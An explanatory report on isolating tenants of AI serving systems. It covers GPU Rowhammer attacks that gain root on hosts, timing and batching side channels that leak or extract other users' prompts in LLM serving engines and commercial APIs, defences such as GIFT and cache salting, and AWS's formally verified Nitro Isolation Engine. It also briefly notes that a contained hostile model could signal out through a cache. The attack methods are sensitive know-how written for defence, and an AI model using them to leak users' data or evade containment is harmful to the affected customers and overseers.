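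### From the GPU to the host, with the IOMMU on

A GPU page table can also point to CPU memory. An attacker who controls a page table can reach all of the host's memory if the IOMMU is off, but only the buffers that the host's driver has set aside for the GPU if the IOMMU is on.

GPUBreach needed access only to those buffers. The driver uses them to receive messages from a management processor on the card, which it didn't check properly before acting on them. The researchers forged a message whose stated length was greater than the driver had room for. When the driver copied the message, it overwrote some of its own data, which let the researchers change a few bytes anywhere in the host kernel's memory and give their program root privileges. The attack also requires certain kernel addresses, which the researchers assumed an attacker could learn through known side channels.

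The IOMMU worked as designed, but NVIDIA's developers had assumed that only trusted parts of the GPU could write to the buffers, much as the developers of the container toolkit had trusted settings from a tenant's image. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. This stage of the attack also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a server card, when they simulated the bit flip, so the driver's weakness is not specific to the A6000.

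The GPUBreach paper suggests that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, which would stop the attack from reaching the host. Keeping page tables physically separate from user data would make the GPU itself harder to take over.

GPUBreach depends on a feature that moves data automatically between CPU and GPU memory. When NVIDIA's virtualization software time-slices one card among several VMs, this feature is off, so the attack doesn't apply.

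The team reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, AWS and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Google paid a $600 bounty.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other groups corrupted GPU page tables with Rowhammer in 2026. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026) describes how GDDRHammer gained access to CPU memory from an Ampere workstation card, while GeForge caused up to 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and obtained root on the host. Both attacks require the IOMMU to be off. That is the default BIOS setting, according to the security writer Schneier in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, so many machines may be exposed unless an administrator has changed it.

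The number of bit flips matters because an attacker needs one in exactly the right place. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much more powerful attack and compares it with the earlier ones.

| Attack | Flips per memory bank on an RTX A6000 | What the attacker gains | Reaches the host with the IOMMU on | Works with error correction on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Damage to a model's weights | Does not target the host | No |
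| GeForge | 2.2 | Root on the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | All GPU memory, then root on the host | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | CPU memory | No | No |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | All GPU memory, then root on the host | Yes | Yes |

The earlier attacks opened the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to their target. GPUThor spends a larger share of its time on the rows next to the target, which required stopping the GPU from merging repeated requests for the same row and working out how often the memory's built-in defence acts. With error correction off, GPUThor took over the A6000 from scratch in about a minute, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

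### What error correction stops and what it misses

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues inferred that one check byte protects each 16-byte block. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in a block, and it can detect two but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single error elsewhere in the block, and the hardware then changes a correct bit and reports no serious problem.

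After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on. ECC stopped that attack and the three that followed, because they rarely flipped two bits close together. It uses about 6% of the card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The GPUBreach paper reports that two cloud providers left ECC off by default on rented cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction built into the memory chips turn it on automatically.

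GPUThor causes so many flips that some fall in the same block. In tests on four banks of an A6000 with ECC on, it caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that the card wrongly treated as repaired.

An attacker can disrupt other tenants even with errors that the card detects, because on this card each such error stops every running program until someone resets the GPU. The researchers could cause about one an hour. They estimate that if each recovery takes around 20 minutes, the machine would be down for about five and a half hours a day.

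They also used detected errors to take over the host. After the card finds an unrepairable error, programs on it keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can still use the corrupted page table. That was long enough for a program prepared in advance to give itself root privileges if the IOMMU was off. The undetected error didn't stop the program, so they could use that error to obtain root even with the IOMMU on.

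ECC still makes the attack much slower. On the A6000, the researchers needed about four days to find suitable flips without triggering the card's repair mechanism, and then under two minutes to carry out the attack. They assumed that the attacker had the card to itself during this time. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gains root on four types of card with ECC enabled. In the paper, the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them enable ECC.

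An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may indicate an attack. But the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and undetected errors don't trigger the card's repair mechanism. For a more lasting fix, manufacturers would have to strengthen error correction or build memory chips that count how often each row is opened.

The team told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA published its notice on 21 August and that the researchers will release their code on 15 November. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, told its members in August that the attack had no entry in the public vulnerability database. An operator who checks only that database could therefore miss it.

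### The memory in data-centre GPUs

The largest AI models mostly run on cards such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. None of these five attacks has flipped a bit in a GPU's HBM, but the evidence is thin. GPUThor tested about 1 GB of memory on one HBM card, the A30, and caused no flips. It also caused none on several newer GDDR6 cards, including the L4 and L40. Either these memories resist Rowhammer or getting past their built-in defences requires a different attack pattern.

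HBM is also vulnerable to Rowhammer in principle. In 2023, Ataberk Olgun and colleagues caused Rowhammer flips in an HBM2 chip on a laboratory test board, where they controlled the memory directly. An attacker on a rented GPU has much less control and must also get past the GPU's caches and the chip's defences. Lin and colleagues report that NVIDIA's notice includes the Hopper and Blackwell generations among those that Rowhammer may affect.

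Nobody has shown whether MIG would contain such an attack. GPUBreach lists this as unknown, partly because MIG is mainly available on cards with HBM. Each partition has its own share of memory, which might keep an attacker's rows away from another tenant's, but NVIDIA's bandwidth guarantees don't specify how rows are arranged on the chip.

From the A100 onwards, data-centre cards can confine an unrepairable error to the program that triggered it, so the hospital's model could keep running after the law firm's program crashed. This works only if the card detects the error, and three flips in one block could still go undetected.

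## Many users on one model: keeping data apart inside the serving software

A GPU partition separates one program from another. It can't separate the hospital's data from the law firm's if both send their questions to the same copy of a model, because one program handles both. The GPU's page table doesn't distinguish between customers within that program's memory, so only the serving software, such as vLLM, can keep their data apart.

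### One batch and one pool of memory

The serving engine handles a request in two stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. In the decode stage, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each decode step has to fetch the model's weights from GPU memory whether it serves one user or thirty, so the engine puts many users' requests into one batch and computes a token for each of them together. With continuous batching, the engine updates the batch after every step, so when the hospital's answer is finished, a waiting request takes its place even if the law firm's answer is still being generated.

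For each token, the KV cache of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, stores two lists of 5,120 numbers in each of the model's 40 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 800 KB per token, so a 2,000-token prompt needs about 1.6 GB. vLLM divides this memory into small blocks, which hold 16 tokens each by default, and assigns them as a conversation grows. A block table lists which blocks belong to which request. It works much like a page table, but no hardware checks it, and a wrong entry can mix one customer's conversation into another's answer.

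In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with CVE-2025-24357, a flaw in vLLM before version 0.8.0 that let an attacker run code inside the engine. They replaced the function that looks up a request's blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves to the model at the same time, and both received a reply greeting Alice. The GPU ran only its usual programs, but they were given the wrong addresses. Ordinary bugs can have similar effects. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug showed some users the titles and histories of other people's chats.

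The arithmetic can leak data too. To save memory and time, many engines round the model's intermediate values to 8 bits, and some calculate one rounding scale from the largest and smallest values in the batch. A large value in the hospital's request then makes the rounding coarser for the law firm's request, which slightly changes the probabilities the law firm gets. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, put an attacker and a victim in a batch of two and recovered 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens by testing which candidates produced the same change. vLLM's online FP8 mode uses a shared scale by default. A separate scale for each token removes the leak and can run faster. A busy service would be harder to attack than this test, because the attacker has to land in the victim's batch and other requests add noise.

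Batching is safe only if no request affects another's result, and some models break this condition by design. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) gives some mixture-of-experts models as an example. These models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In one version, each part selects tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens compete with another's.

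### How a fast reply reveals someone else's text

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's instructions or a long document, so the engine keeps blocks from earlier requests and reuses them when a new prompt begins the same way. According to Addagada's *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), vLLM finds a match by hashing the first 16 tokens, then hashing the next 16 together with the previous hash, and so on. Two prompts can therefore share blocks only up to the point where they first differ. By default, the hash depends only on the text, not on who sent it.

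Suppose the hospital pastes a 2,119-token draft settlement into its assistant, and the law firm, which represents the other side, has the same draft. The law firm sends the draft as its own prompt and times the first token of the reply. In Addagada's measurements of a seven-billion-parameter model on an A100, the first token for a shared text of this length took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine processed the text from scratch and 32.8 milliseconds when the text was in the cache. If the first token arrived after about 33 milliseconds, the law firm would know that somebody had recently sent the draft.

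Recovering unknown text is much harder. Reuse saved 116.8 milliseconds over about 132 blocks, or a little under a millisecond per block, so a correct guess at the next 16 tokens barely changes the timing. If the model's vocabulary has 152,000 tokens, there are also about 10<sup>83</sup> possible blocks. But if the prompt follows a known template and the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, there are just 100 million possibilities, and checking one particular number takes a single request. Addagada concludes that large blocks do not protect such prompts. By the same timings, though, the attacker would see a clear difference only if a long stretch of known text came after the number.

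### Measurements on commercial services and open engines

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. Where they found it, they checked who shared the cache. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then an unrelated account sent a prompt whose first 95% was the same. The researchers compared 250 response times for these partly matching prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. They counted a difference as real only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tries.

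Seven of the eight providers that cached prompts shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this affected a model that turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. After researchers reported these results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

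The same team could not extract a stranger's prompt, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating the measurement can't confirm a guess, since the guess enters the cache as soon as the attacker sends it. Laboratory attacks on open engines have gone further. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists an 89% success rate for an attack called EarlyBird, at about 113 requests per token, and 95% for whole prompts with another called PromptPeek, at 148 to 306 requests per token. Gu and colleagues doubt that EarlyBird threatens real services, because its test had no network delay, used knowledge of what prompts to expect and cleared the cache between measurements. EarlyBird also relied on one-token blocks, which vLLM no longer supports.

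Other customers' traffic can hide the difference in response time between cached and uncached prompts. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this difference on a working vLLM server with an eight-billion-parameter model. With only the server's normal traffic, the average difference was 0.78 times the typical variation in response times. Two programs sending continuous requests reduced it to 0.21. The main tests used one small machine, and a few runs on another engine, SGLang, were inconclusive. Abu Bakar does not call heavy traffic a defence, and an attacker could wait until traffic is light.

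Providers' fixes also depend on being able to tell customers apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing of cached text between accounts that contacted the providers directly. Sharing returned when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests under its own account, so they all appear to the provider to come from one organisation. At Groq, every probe from a second OpenRouter account reused cached text. Groq's replies included a count of cached tokens, so an attacker could detect the reuse without timing the responses. The evidence for OpenAI was much weaker, with reuse in 4.8% of probes. The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials.

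### GIFT: labels that follow each user's data

The Alice and Bob attack changed the block table itself, so a separate cache for each customer would not have prevented it. Shi and colleagues designed their system, GIFT, on the assumption that an attacker may control the whole serving engine. Users must still trust the operating system, the hypervisor and a 5,600-line monitor, which runs in its own virtual machine and has sole control of the GPUs. A variant called GIFT-CC puts the monitor in a confidential VM, so that users need not trust the host.

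The hospital's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with the hospital's key. vLLM can still schedule the request, because scheduling depends only on where data should go, not on what it contains. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and labels that memory with the hospital's name. If vLLM misidentifies the tokens as the law firm's, the monitor uses the wrong key and decryption fails.

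Each GPU program has a rule for how labels move from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a batch has the hospital's data in row 1 and the law firm's in row 2, and a program adds the same model parameters to both rows. The rule checks that the parameters carry the model's label, then labels each output row with the owner of its input row. The attention program later combines each row with the KV cache of its conversation, so its rule checks the owner of every cache block the program will read. In the Alice and Bob attack, Bob's row would have pointed to Alice's blocks, and the monitor would have refused to start the program. When an answer leaves the GPU, the monitor encrypts it with its owner's key.

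The monitor also prevents programs from reading unlabeled memory, which protects data left over from earlier requests. If one program is still writing to a block, any other program that needs to read it must wait. Otherwise the block could still carry Alice's label after Bob's data had started to arrive.

Earlier systems that tracked data through GPU programs added instructions to those programs, which slowed them by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7. GIFT keeps one label for a whole row or block and checks the rules on the CPU while the GPU works on earlier programs. On a server with eight A800 GPUs, it reduced throughput by up to 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with DistServe, another serving engine. GIFT-CC reduced throughput by up to 6.7% on an H100, or 10.7% when a small model drafted tokens for the large one to check. Most of the 10.7% loss came from NVIDIA's encrypted link between CPU and GPU.

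Shi and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for 29 families of GPU programs. They checked the rules with a tool that explores the possible paths through a program, but first had to translate the GPU code into C++, partly by hand. A new program needs a new rule, and if its source code is secret, the rule has to be inferred from its behaviour and may miss a leak. GIFT also depends on the security of NVIDIA's driver, which NVIDIA has repeatedly patched and through which GPUBreach took over a host. The researchers justify this dependence by citing a decade without public vulnerabilities in CUDA. GIFT makes an attack like GPUBreach harder because it runs only GPU programs that the monitor has registered.

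GIFT leaves timing leaks to other defences, but its encryption probably removes much of the prefix reuse that causes them. It adds a random number to every token, so two separately encrypted copies of a prompt look different to vLLM. The researchers don't list prefix reuse among the features they enabled in their tests, so a service that relies on it might lose more than 4% of its throughput. An operator that filters prompts would also have to move its filter to the user's device or into the monitor.

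### Simpler remedies and their costs

vLLM already lets an operator separate caches with a salt, a secret value for each customer that goes into the hash of the first block. Every later hash depends on the first, so the law firm's prompts can never match the hospital's. One salt per organisation lets the hospital's doctors reuse each other's text, but a doctor could then probe for a colleague's prompts.

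Estimates of how much separate caches slow serving vary widely. Gu and colleagues expect the slowdown to be small, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings, while *CachePrune* (2026) warns that separate caches cancel much of the benefit of caching. Data from Chu and colleagues suggest that the slowdown depends on the workload. In one set of multi-turn chats, 31% of the text could be reused within a user's own requests and only 9% between users. In a set of varied single tasks, the figures were 0% and 63%. Separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model.

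Much of the text that unrelated users' prompts have in common is an application's standing instructions. Addagada proposes adding the salt only where private text begins, and estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved if the first 2,000 of 2,119 tokens were common to all. That figure was calculated from the A100 timings, not measured in a test of the defence.

Another approach keeps the shared cache but delays suspicious replies. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) counts how many different continuations users try after a sensitive piece of text. Once there are too many, it delays the reply to every prompt that begins with that text, so that the prompt seems not to be in the cache. The GPU does other work during the delay. The success rates of three attacks fell to 0.4% or less, and ordinary requests took at most 1.5% longer to start. In the same tests, separate caches added 44% to 46%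 to the start time on a 14-billion-parameter model. But Mirage doesn't delay the reply to the first guess, and the law firm needed only one guess to learn about the draft settlement.

An engine could also run every batch at a fixed size and fill the empty places with dummy requests, so that response times reveal less about how busy other customers are. With eight real requests in a batch of 32, three quarters of the batch would be dummies. The law firm could still detect cached text, and a shared rounding scale would still leak information.

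Giving each customer a separate engine means customers no longer share a batch, cache or block table, but it doesn't hide network traffic. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an attack on services that send each token in its own encrypted packet. The attacker could infer the topic of 55% of the responses from packet lengths alone.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
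| Cache per user | Timing probes by other users | Leaks within a batch; a hijacked engine | 2.3% to 46% more time to first token in the tests above |
| Cache per organisation | Probes by outsiders | Probes by colleagues, or through a gateway's pooled account | Less than a cache per user |
| Delayed replies (Mirage) | Reconstruction by many guesses | The first guess | Up to 1.5% for ordinary requests |
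| Separate rounding scale per token | Leaks through shared rounding | Cache timing | None, or a gain in speed |
| Fixed batch size | Some signs of other customers' activity | Cache timing; shared rounding | Computation spent on dummies |
| GIFT | Mixing of users' data by a faulty or hijacked engine | Timing | Up to 5% fewer requests at the same speed |
| Engine per customer | All leaks through a shared engine | Network traffic; the hardware and host below | A full copy of the model each |

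### Why providers share engines, and when they needn't

Providers share one model among many customers because large models need so much memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 140 GB of weights, which need at least two 80 GB GPUs. Giving a hundred customers their own engines would therefore take at least 200 GPUs, and each customer's GPUs would sit idle between requests. A shared engine reads the weights once per step for the whole batch of requests, so providers can sell the service to people who ask only a few questions a day.

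This argument weakens as a customer grows. If requests from the hospital's own doctors keep a batch full all day, adding the law firm's requests saves little, and a separate engine costs the hospital hardly more than its share of a common one. The argument is also weaker for small models. A seven-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB for its weights, so several customers can each have a copy on one card, within the limits of GPU partitioning.

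The cost of GPUs also doesn't justify sharing cached text between unrelated users, because an engine can batch the hospital's requests with the law firm's and still keep a separate cache for each. Keeping the caches separate means repeating some prefill work, but not much in long chats, where most of the reuse is within one user's conversation.

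## A hypervisor with a machine-checked proof: the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

When customers run their own serving engines in separate virtual machines, the hypervisor has to isolate those machines from each other. Researchers have found serious flaws in the KVM hypervisor, and testing cannot prove that a hypervisor has no flaws left. On its newest servers, AWS has moved the code that isolates virtual machines into a small separate program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and has mathematically proved that much of this program behaves as specified.

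### What the engine took over from the hypervisor

The Nitro System is the hardware and software beneath AWS's virtual machines, which AWS calls instances. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes custom cards that handle networking and storage outside the main processor, a security chip that protects the server's firmware from unauthorised changes, and a hypervisor with no shell or remote login that an administrator could use. The hypervisor uses core KVM technology, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves*.

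This hypervisor had enforced isolation since 2017. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the hypervisor also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and that its developers didn't design it with a proof in mind.

On servers with Graviton5, an AWS-designed processor, the engine runs beneath the hypervisor and controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, register contents and devices. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory each one gets and when each runs. To carry out any decision that involves a customer's data, it has to send a request to the engine, which checks it before acting.

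According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the engine controls access to memory by managing what Arm processors such as Graviton5 call stage-two translation tables. The processor translates each address in a virtual machine twice. The virtual machine's own kernel fills in the first table, which leads to what that kernel takes to be a physical address. The second table gives the real location. If an attacker takes over the hypervisor and asks the engine to add page 900, which belongs to the hospital, to the law firm's second table, the engine has to refuse. The hypervisor can't edit the table itself or read the page directly.

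The attacker could still stop the hospital's virtual machine from ever running, because scheduling remains with the hypervisor. AWS's list of proved properties doesn't include availability.

John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981 for a component like this, which enforces isolation but doesn't decide how to allocate resources. Leaving those decisions out makes a proof feasible, because a proof has to account for every path through the code it covers, and scheduling and allocation code has many paths and changes often. If the engine checks every request regardless of why the hypervisor sent it, the proof doesn't need to cover the code that decides what to request.

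### Earlier proofs: seL4 and SeKVM

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved such properties before AWS did. They were the first to show that a machine-checked proof of a realistic operating system was possible, and they later proved an information-flow property for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the kernel. If an administrator configures the kernel in a specified way, programs in one compartment can learn about another only through the channels that the configuration permits. The developers assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct, and the proof didn't cover some covert channels.

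SeKVM, developed at Columbia University, applied this approach to virtual machines. Its developers divided KVM into a small trusted core and a much larger remainder, and proved that the core keeps each virtual machine's data confidential and intact even if the remainder misbehaves. Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* calls it the first system to guarantee the security of virtual machines in the cloud through a mathematical proof. Jason Nieh, one of its developers, also stressed that SeKVM runs on several processors at once. This makes a proof harder because the processors' steps can occur in many different orders.

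AWS claims that the Nitro Isolation Engine is the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. This doesn't conflict with the claim made for SeKVM, which was a research system. Mulligan names both seL4 and SeKVM as inspirations, and the engine's division of labour closely resembles SeKVM's.

### Proving that the code does what it should

AWS wrote its proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 by June 2026. Reviewers don't have to read every line, because Isabelle checks the reasoning. But someone does have to read the statements AWS proved and its model of the machine, because a correct proof of the wrong statement wouldn't show that the hypervisor is secure.

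The engine's developers wrote it in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. They used only a subset, which they call μRust ("micro Rust"), that leaves out the features that are hardest to reason about. They then defined in Isabelle exactly what each construct in the subset does.

Each function has a contract with a precondition, which describes the states in which a caller may use the function, and a postcondition, which describes the result. AWS proved that whenever a function starts in a state that satisfies its precondition, it finishes and satisfies its postcondition. Memory safety and the absence of runtime errors follow from this, because a function that crashed or wrote past the end of a buffer would violate its contract.

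One contract covers a virtual processor that requests to be turned on. It must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return the error code "AlreadyOn" and leave the rest of the system unchanged. The second requirement is harder to test, because a faulty version of the function could return the right code and also overwrite a neighbour's register, which a tester would notice only by checking that register.

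To prove that a function meets its contract, AWS works backwards from the result to the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that guarantees the result. For example, a function might add two numbers, x and y, and store the sum in 8 bits, which can hold at most 255. The weakest precondition is that x + y is no more than 255. If the contract limits x to 100 and y to 150, the sum can't exceed 250 and the proof succeeds. If the contract allows y to reach 200, the proof fails, and the developer has to add a check or tighten the contract.

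Code that runs on several processor cores also needs locks, so that two cores don't change the same table at once. Mulligan reports that AWS proved its locks correct separately, using two other tools, Iris and Verus. Amazon Science leaves the explanation of how AWS reasons about concurrent code to a later article, so this part of the argument is harder for outsiders to assess.

### Noninterference, with two virtual machines

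Correct code can still leak data if its specification allows it. For example, an engine that passed a memory page from one customer to another without clearing it would be functionally correct if the specification required it. AWS therefore proved confidentiality as a separate theorem, using a property called noninterference.

Let s and t be two possible states of the whole machine, and write s ~ t if a particular observer sees the same thing in both. Here the observer is the law firm's virtual machine. The states can differ in anything hidden from it, such as the hospital's data. Noninterference requires that, for all states s and t and every action a:

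**if s ~ t, then step(s, a) ~ step(t, a)**

Here step(s, a) is the state after action a is performed in state s. If no single action can make the two states distinguishable, no sequence of actions can either, because each action starts from a pair that the observer couldn't tell apart. The law firm therefore never learns which of the two states the machine started in.

A toy example shows how the property can fail. The hospital's virtual machine has one page of memory, which holds a secret number. The number is 7 in state s and 4 in state t, and the two states are otherwise identical. The hospital shuts down its virtual machine, and the engine gives the page to the law firm.

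| What the law firm can read | Starting from s | Starting from t | Can it tell them apart? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the page changes hands | Its own data | The same data | No |
| Afterwards, if the engine doesn't clear the page | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Afterwards, if the engine clears the page first | 0 | 0 | No |

If memory isn't cleared, the states start out indistinguishable and end up distinguishable, which violates noninterference. According to Amazon Science, the real engine always clears memory before another virtual machine can use it.

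Noninterference also rules out leaks in which nobody copies the secret. Say the hospital's virtual machine is still running, and the engine refuses the law firm's requests for memory whenever the hospital's number is above 5. The law firm gets an error in state s and a page in state t, so it learns something about the number without seeing it. A rule that only forbade the law firm from reading the hospital's page would allow this leak.

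A virtual machine has to release some information to be useful. If the hospital's virtual machine asks to shut down, for example, the hypervisor has to learn of the request. The theorem therefore makes an exception for permitted flows of information, as Chong, Dockins and colleagues explain in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk. They describe its definition of an observer as expansive. A broad definition makes the theorem stronger, but each permitted flow makes it weaker, so a reviewer would want to see the list of exceptions early.

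Integrity is simpler to define. An operation on one virtual machine must leave the private state of every other one unchanged. While the hospital owns its page, no operation on the law firm's virtual machine may change the 7 stored there.

AWS proved noninterference for a simplified description of the engine, because proving it directly on the detailed code would be unwieldy. In this description, each hypercall (a request to the engine) happens in one indivisible step. AWS then connected the description to the detailed specification with a further proof, a technique called refinement.

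### How much of the engine the proof covers

AWS's statements about what the proof covers have become narrower. In December 2025, Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". In the June 2026 launch announcement, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi wrote that the proof covers only the hypercalls that start, run and remove a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues give the most detailed account.

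| Part of the system | Status in AWS's 2026 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | Proved |
| Power management for virtual machines, and various utility hypercalls | Proved |
| Aborts (the exceptions raised when, for example, a program uses an address with no valid translation) | Partly proved |
| Management of PCI devices, the class that includes GPUs | Planned |
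| The virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to virtual machines | Planned |
| The Rust compiler and the hardware | Assumed correct |

The unproved code is part of the same privileged program as the proved code, so a mistake in it could still break isolation. AWS tests the unproved code conventionally and also uses Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs exhaustively up to a set limit.

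The assumption about hardware is broad. If a Rowhammer attack flipped a bit in a stage-two table, the law firm's virtual machine could gain access to the hospital's page even if every line of the engine were correct. This attack is hypothetical on Graviton5, but GPUBreach used the same kind of failure to take over a GPU's page tables.

### Timing and shared caches

Suppose the engine in the toy example clears the hospital's page before handing it over, but takes 10 microseconds when the secret number is above 5 and 2 microseconds otherwise. The page contains 0 in both cases, so the proof succeeds if the model records only what is in memory. But the law firm could still tell the two cases apart with an accurate clock. The leak would make the proof fail only if the model treated elapsed time as something the law firm can observe.

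Saidi, Amazon Science, and Chong and colleagues all describe the proof without saying whether it models timing or caches. AWS refers readers to a white paper for the proof's full scope and assumptions. Unless that document says otherwise, a customer should assume that the theorem doesn't cover timing, just as seL4's proof didn't cover certain covert channels.

Caches are the best-known source of such leaks between virtual machines. In 2017, researchers demonstrated a cache covert channel between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. A common way to build such a channel relies on the fact that each memory address can occupy only a few places in the cache. The receiver fills some of these places with its own data. To send a 1, the sender reads enough of its own memory to push that data out, and to send a 0 it does nothing. The receiver then times how long it takes to read its data again, which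 is longer if the sender sent a 1.

Neither program in this exchange accesses the other's memory, so the engine has no forbidden request to refuse. The message gets through even though the translation tables stay correct and the contents of memory stay private.

AWS deals with this problem in its server design. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that on most instances each customer has its own processor cores. Neighbours therefore don't share the small level 1 and level 2 caches, which most known attacks have targeted at least in part. Cheaper "burstable" instances can take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears leftover state at each switch. Only the A1 instance type, whose level 2 cache is also its last and largest, shares that cache between customers.

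Instances of some sizes share the large last-level cache with other customers' instances. AWS says that different customers don't use the same cache lines simultaneously, but the method described above doesn't require them to. Graviton5 has 192 cores and 192 MB of level 3 cache, according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026), so a customer who rents only a few cores may well share that cache with others. The 2017 demonstration predates this processor, so it doesn't show how well such a channel would work on it. A customer can avoid the risk by renting an instance large enough to fill every core that shares a cache, or by paying for a machine with no other customers.

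Proofs can include timing. AWS proved that secrets have a negligible effect on how long its encryption library, s2n-tls, takes to run. Proving this for a hypervisor is harder, because a virtual machine's timing also depends on the activity of other virtual machines on the same host and on processor details that may be undocumented. Leaving timing out of the proof matters most when the workload itself is the adversary. The Guillotine proposal, described in a later section, calls for a verified hypervisor to contain a hostile model, and such a model could deliberately send signals through a cache.

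### Who has checked the proof

Isabelle checks that the theorems follow from the model, but people, preferably outside AWS, have to check that the model matches a Graviton5 server and that the theorems state the properties customers need. Saidi wrote in June 2026 that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, so at launch customers had to rely largely on AWS's description of what it had proved.

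Wilson's presentation lists a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group as independent validation of Nitro. The review predates AWS's announcement of the engine. NCC Group examined claims about the design of the interfaces that AWS's administrators use and found no gaps that would compromise those claims. Its findings support AWS's statement that administrators can't access customers' data, but they are not evidence about the proof.

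AWS has made some of the work public. In 2025 it published AutoCorrode, the library it built its proofs about Rust code on, so outsiders can examine the method. It also organised a 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, with exercises based on the engine's proofs. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is among those presenting the project with Chong. His involvement lends the work credibility, but he is not an outside reviewer.

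Even published proofs about the source code wouldn't show that a particular server is running a program built from that code. The hospital would need an attestation report that covers the engine, or it would have to trust AWS on this point.

### Which AI workloads benefit

The engine is always on for Graviton5 instances, the first of which were the M9g and M9gd. These instances have no GPU, but they can run small models, and Amazon (2025) claims that M9g does so up to 35% faster than the previous generation. They also suit the ordinary computing that AI agents do between calls to a model, such as running code and using tools. InfoQ reports that Meta has agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its agents. It also quotes a Reddit commenter who considers these normal processor cores labelled as AI for marketing.

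For agents, though, the proof is directly useful. If the law firm's agent downloads a malicious program that takes over its virtual machine, the engine has to keep that program out of the hospital's virtual machine. More customers may soon have this protection, because in December 2026 AWS announced further Graviton5 instances for agents and for memory-intensive programs, according to TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026).

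It is unclear how much the engine slows programs down. M9g costs 9% more than its predecessor and computes about 25% faster, but those figures are for the whole product. Customers can't switch the engine off to measure its effect.

AWS has announced the engine only for Graviton5 instances, so the proof doesn't extend to the large models that run on GPUs. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026) describes a new version of Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, and a new AWS server with 72 linked NVIDIA GPUs, but doesn't connect either with the engine. Even if a server with these chips used Graviton5 as its main processor, the proof would not yet cover the code that assigns GPUs to virtual machines. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that AWS's Nitro Sandboxes, which put each container in a Firecracker virtual machine, don't support GPU passthrough.

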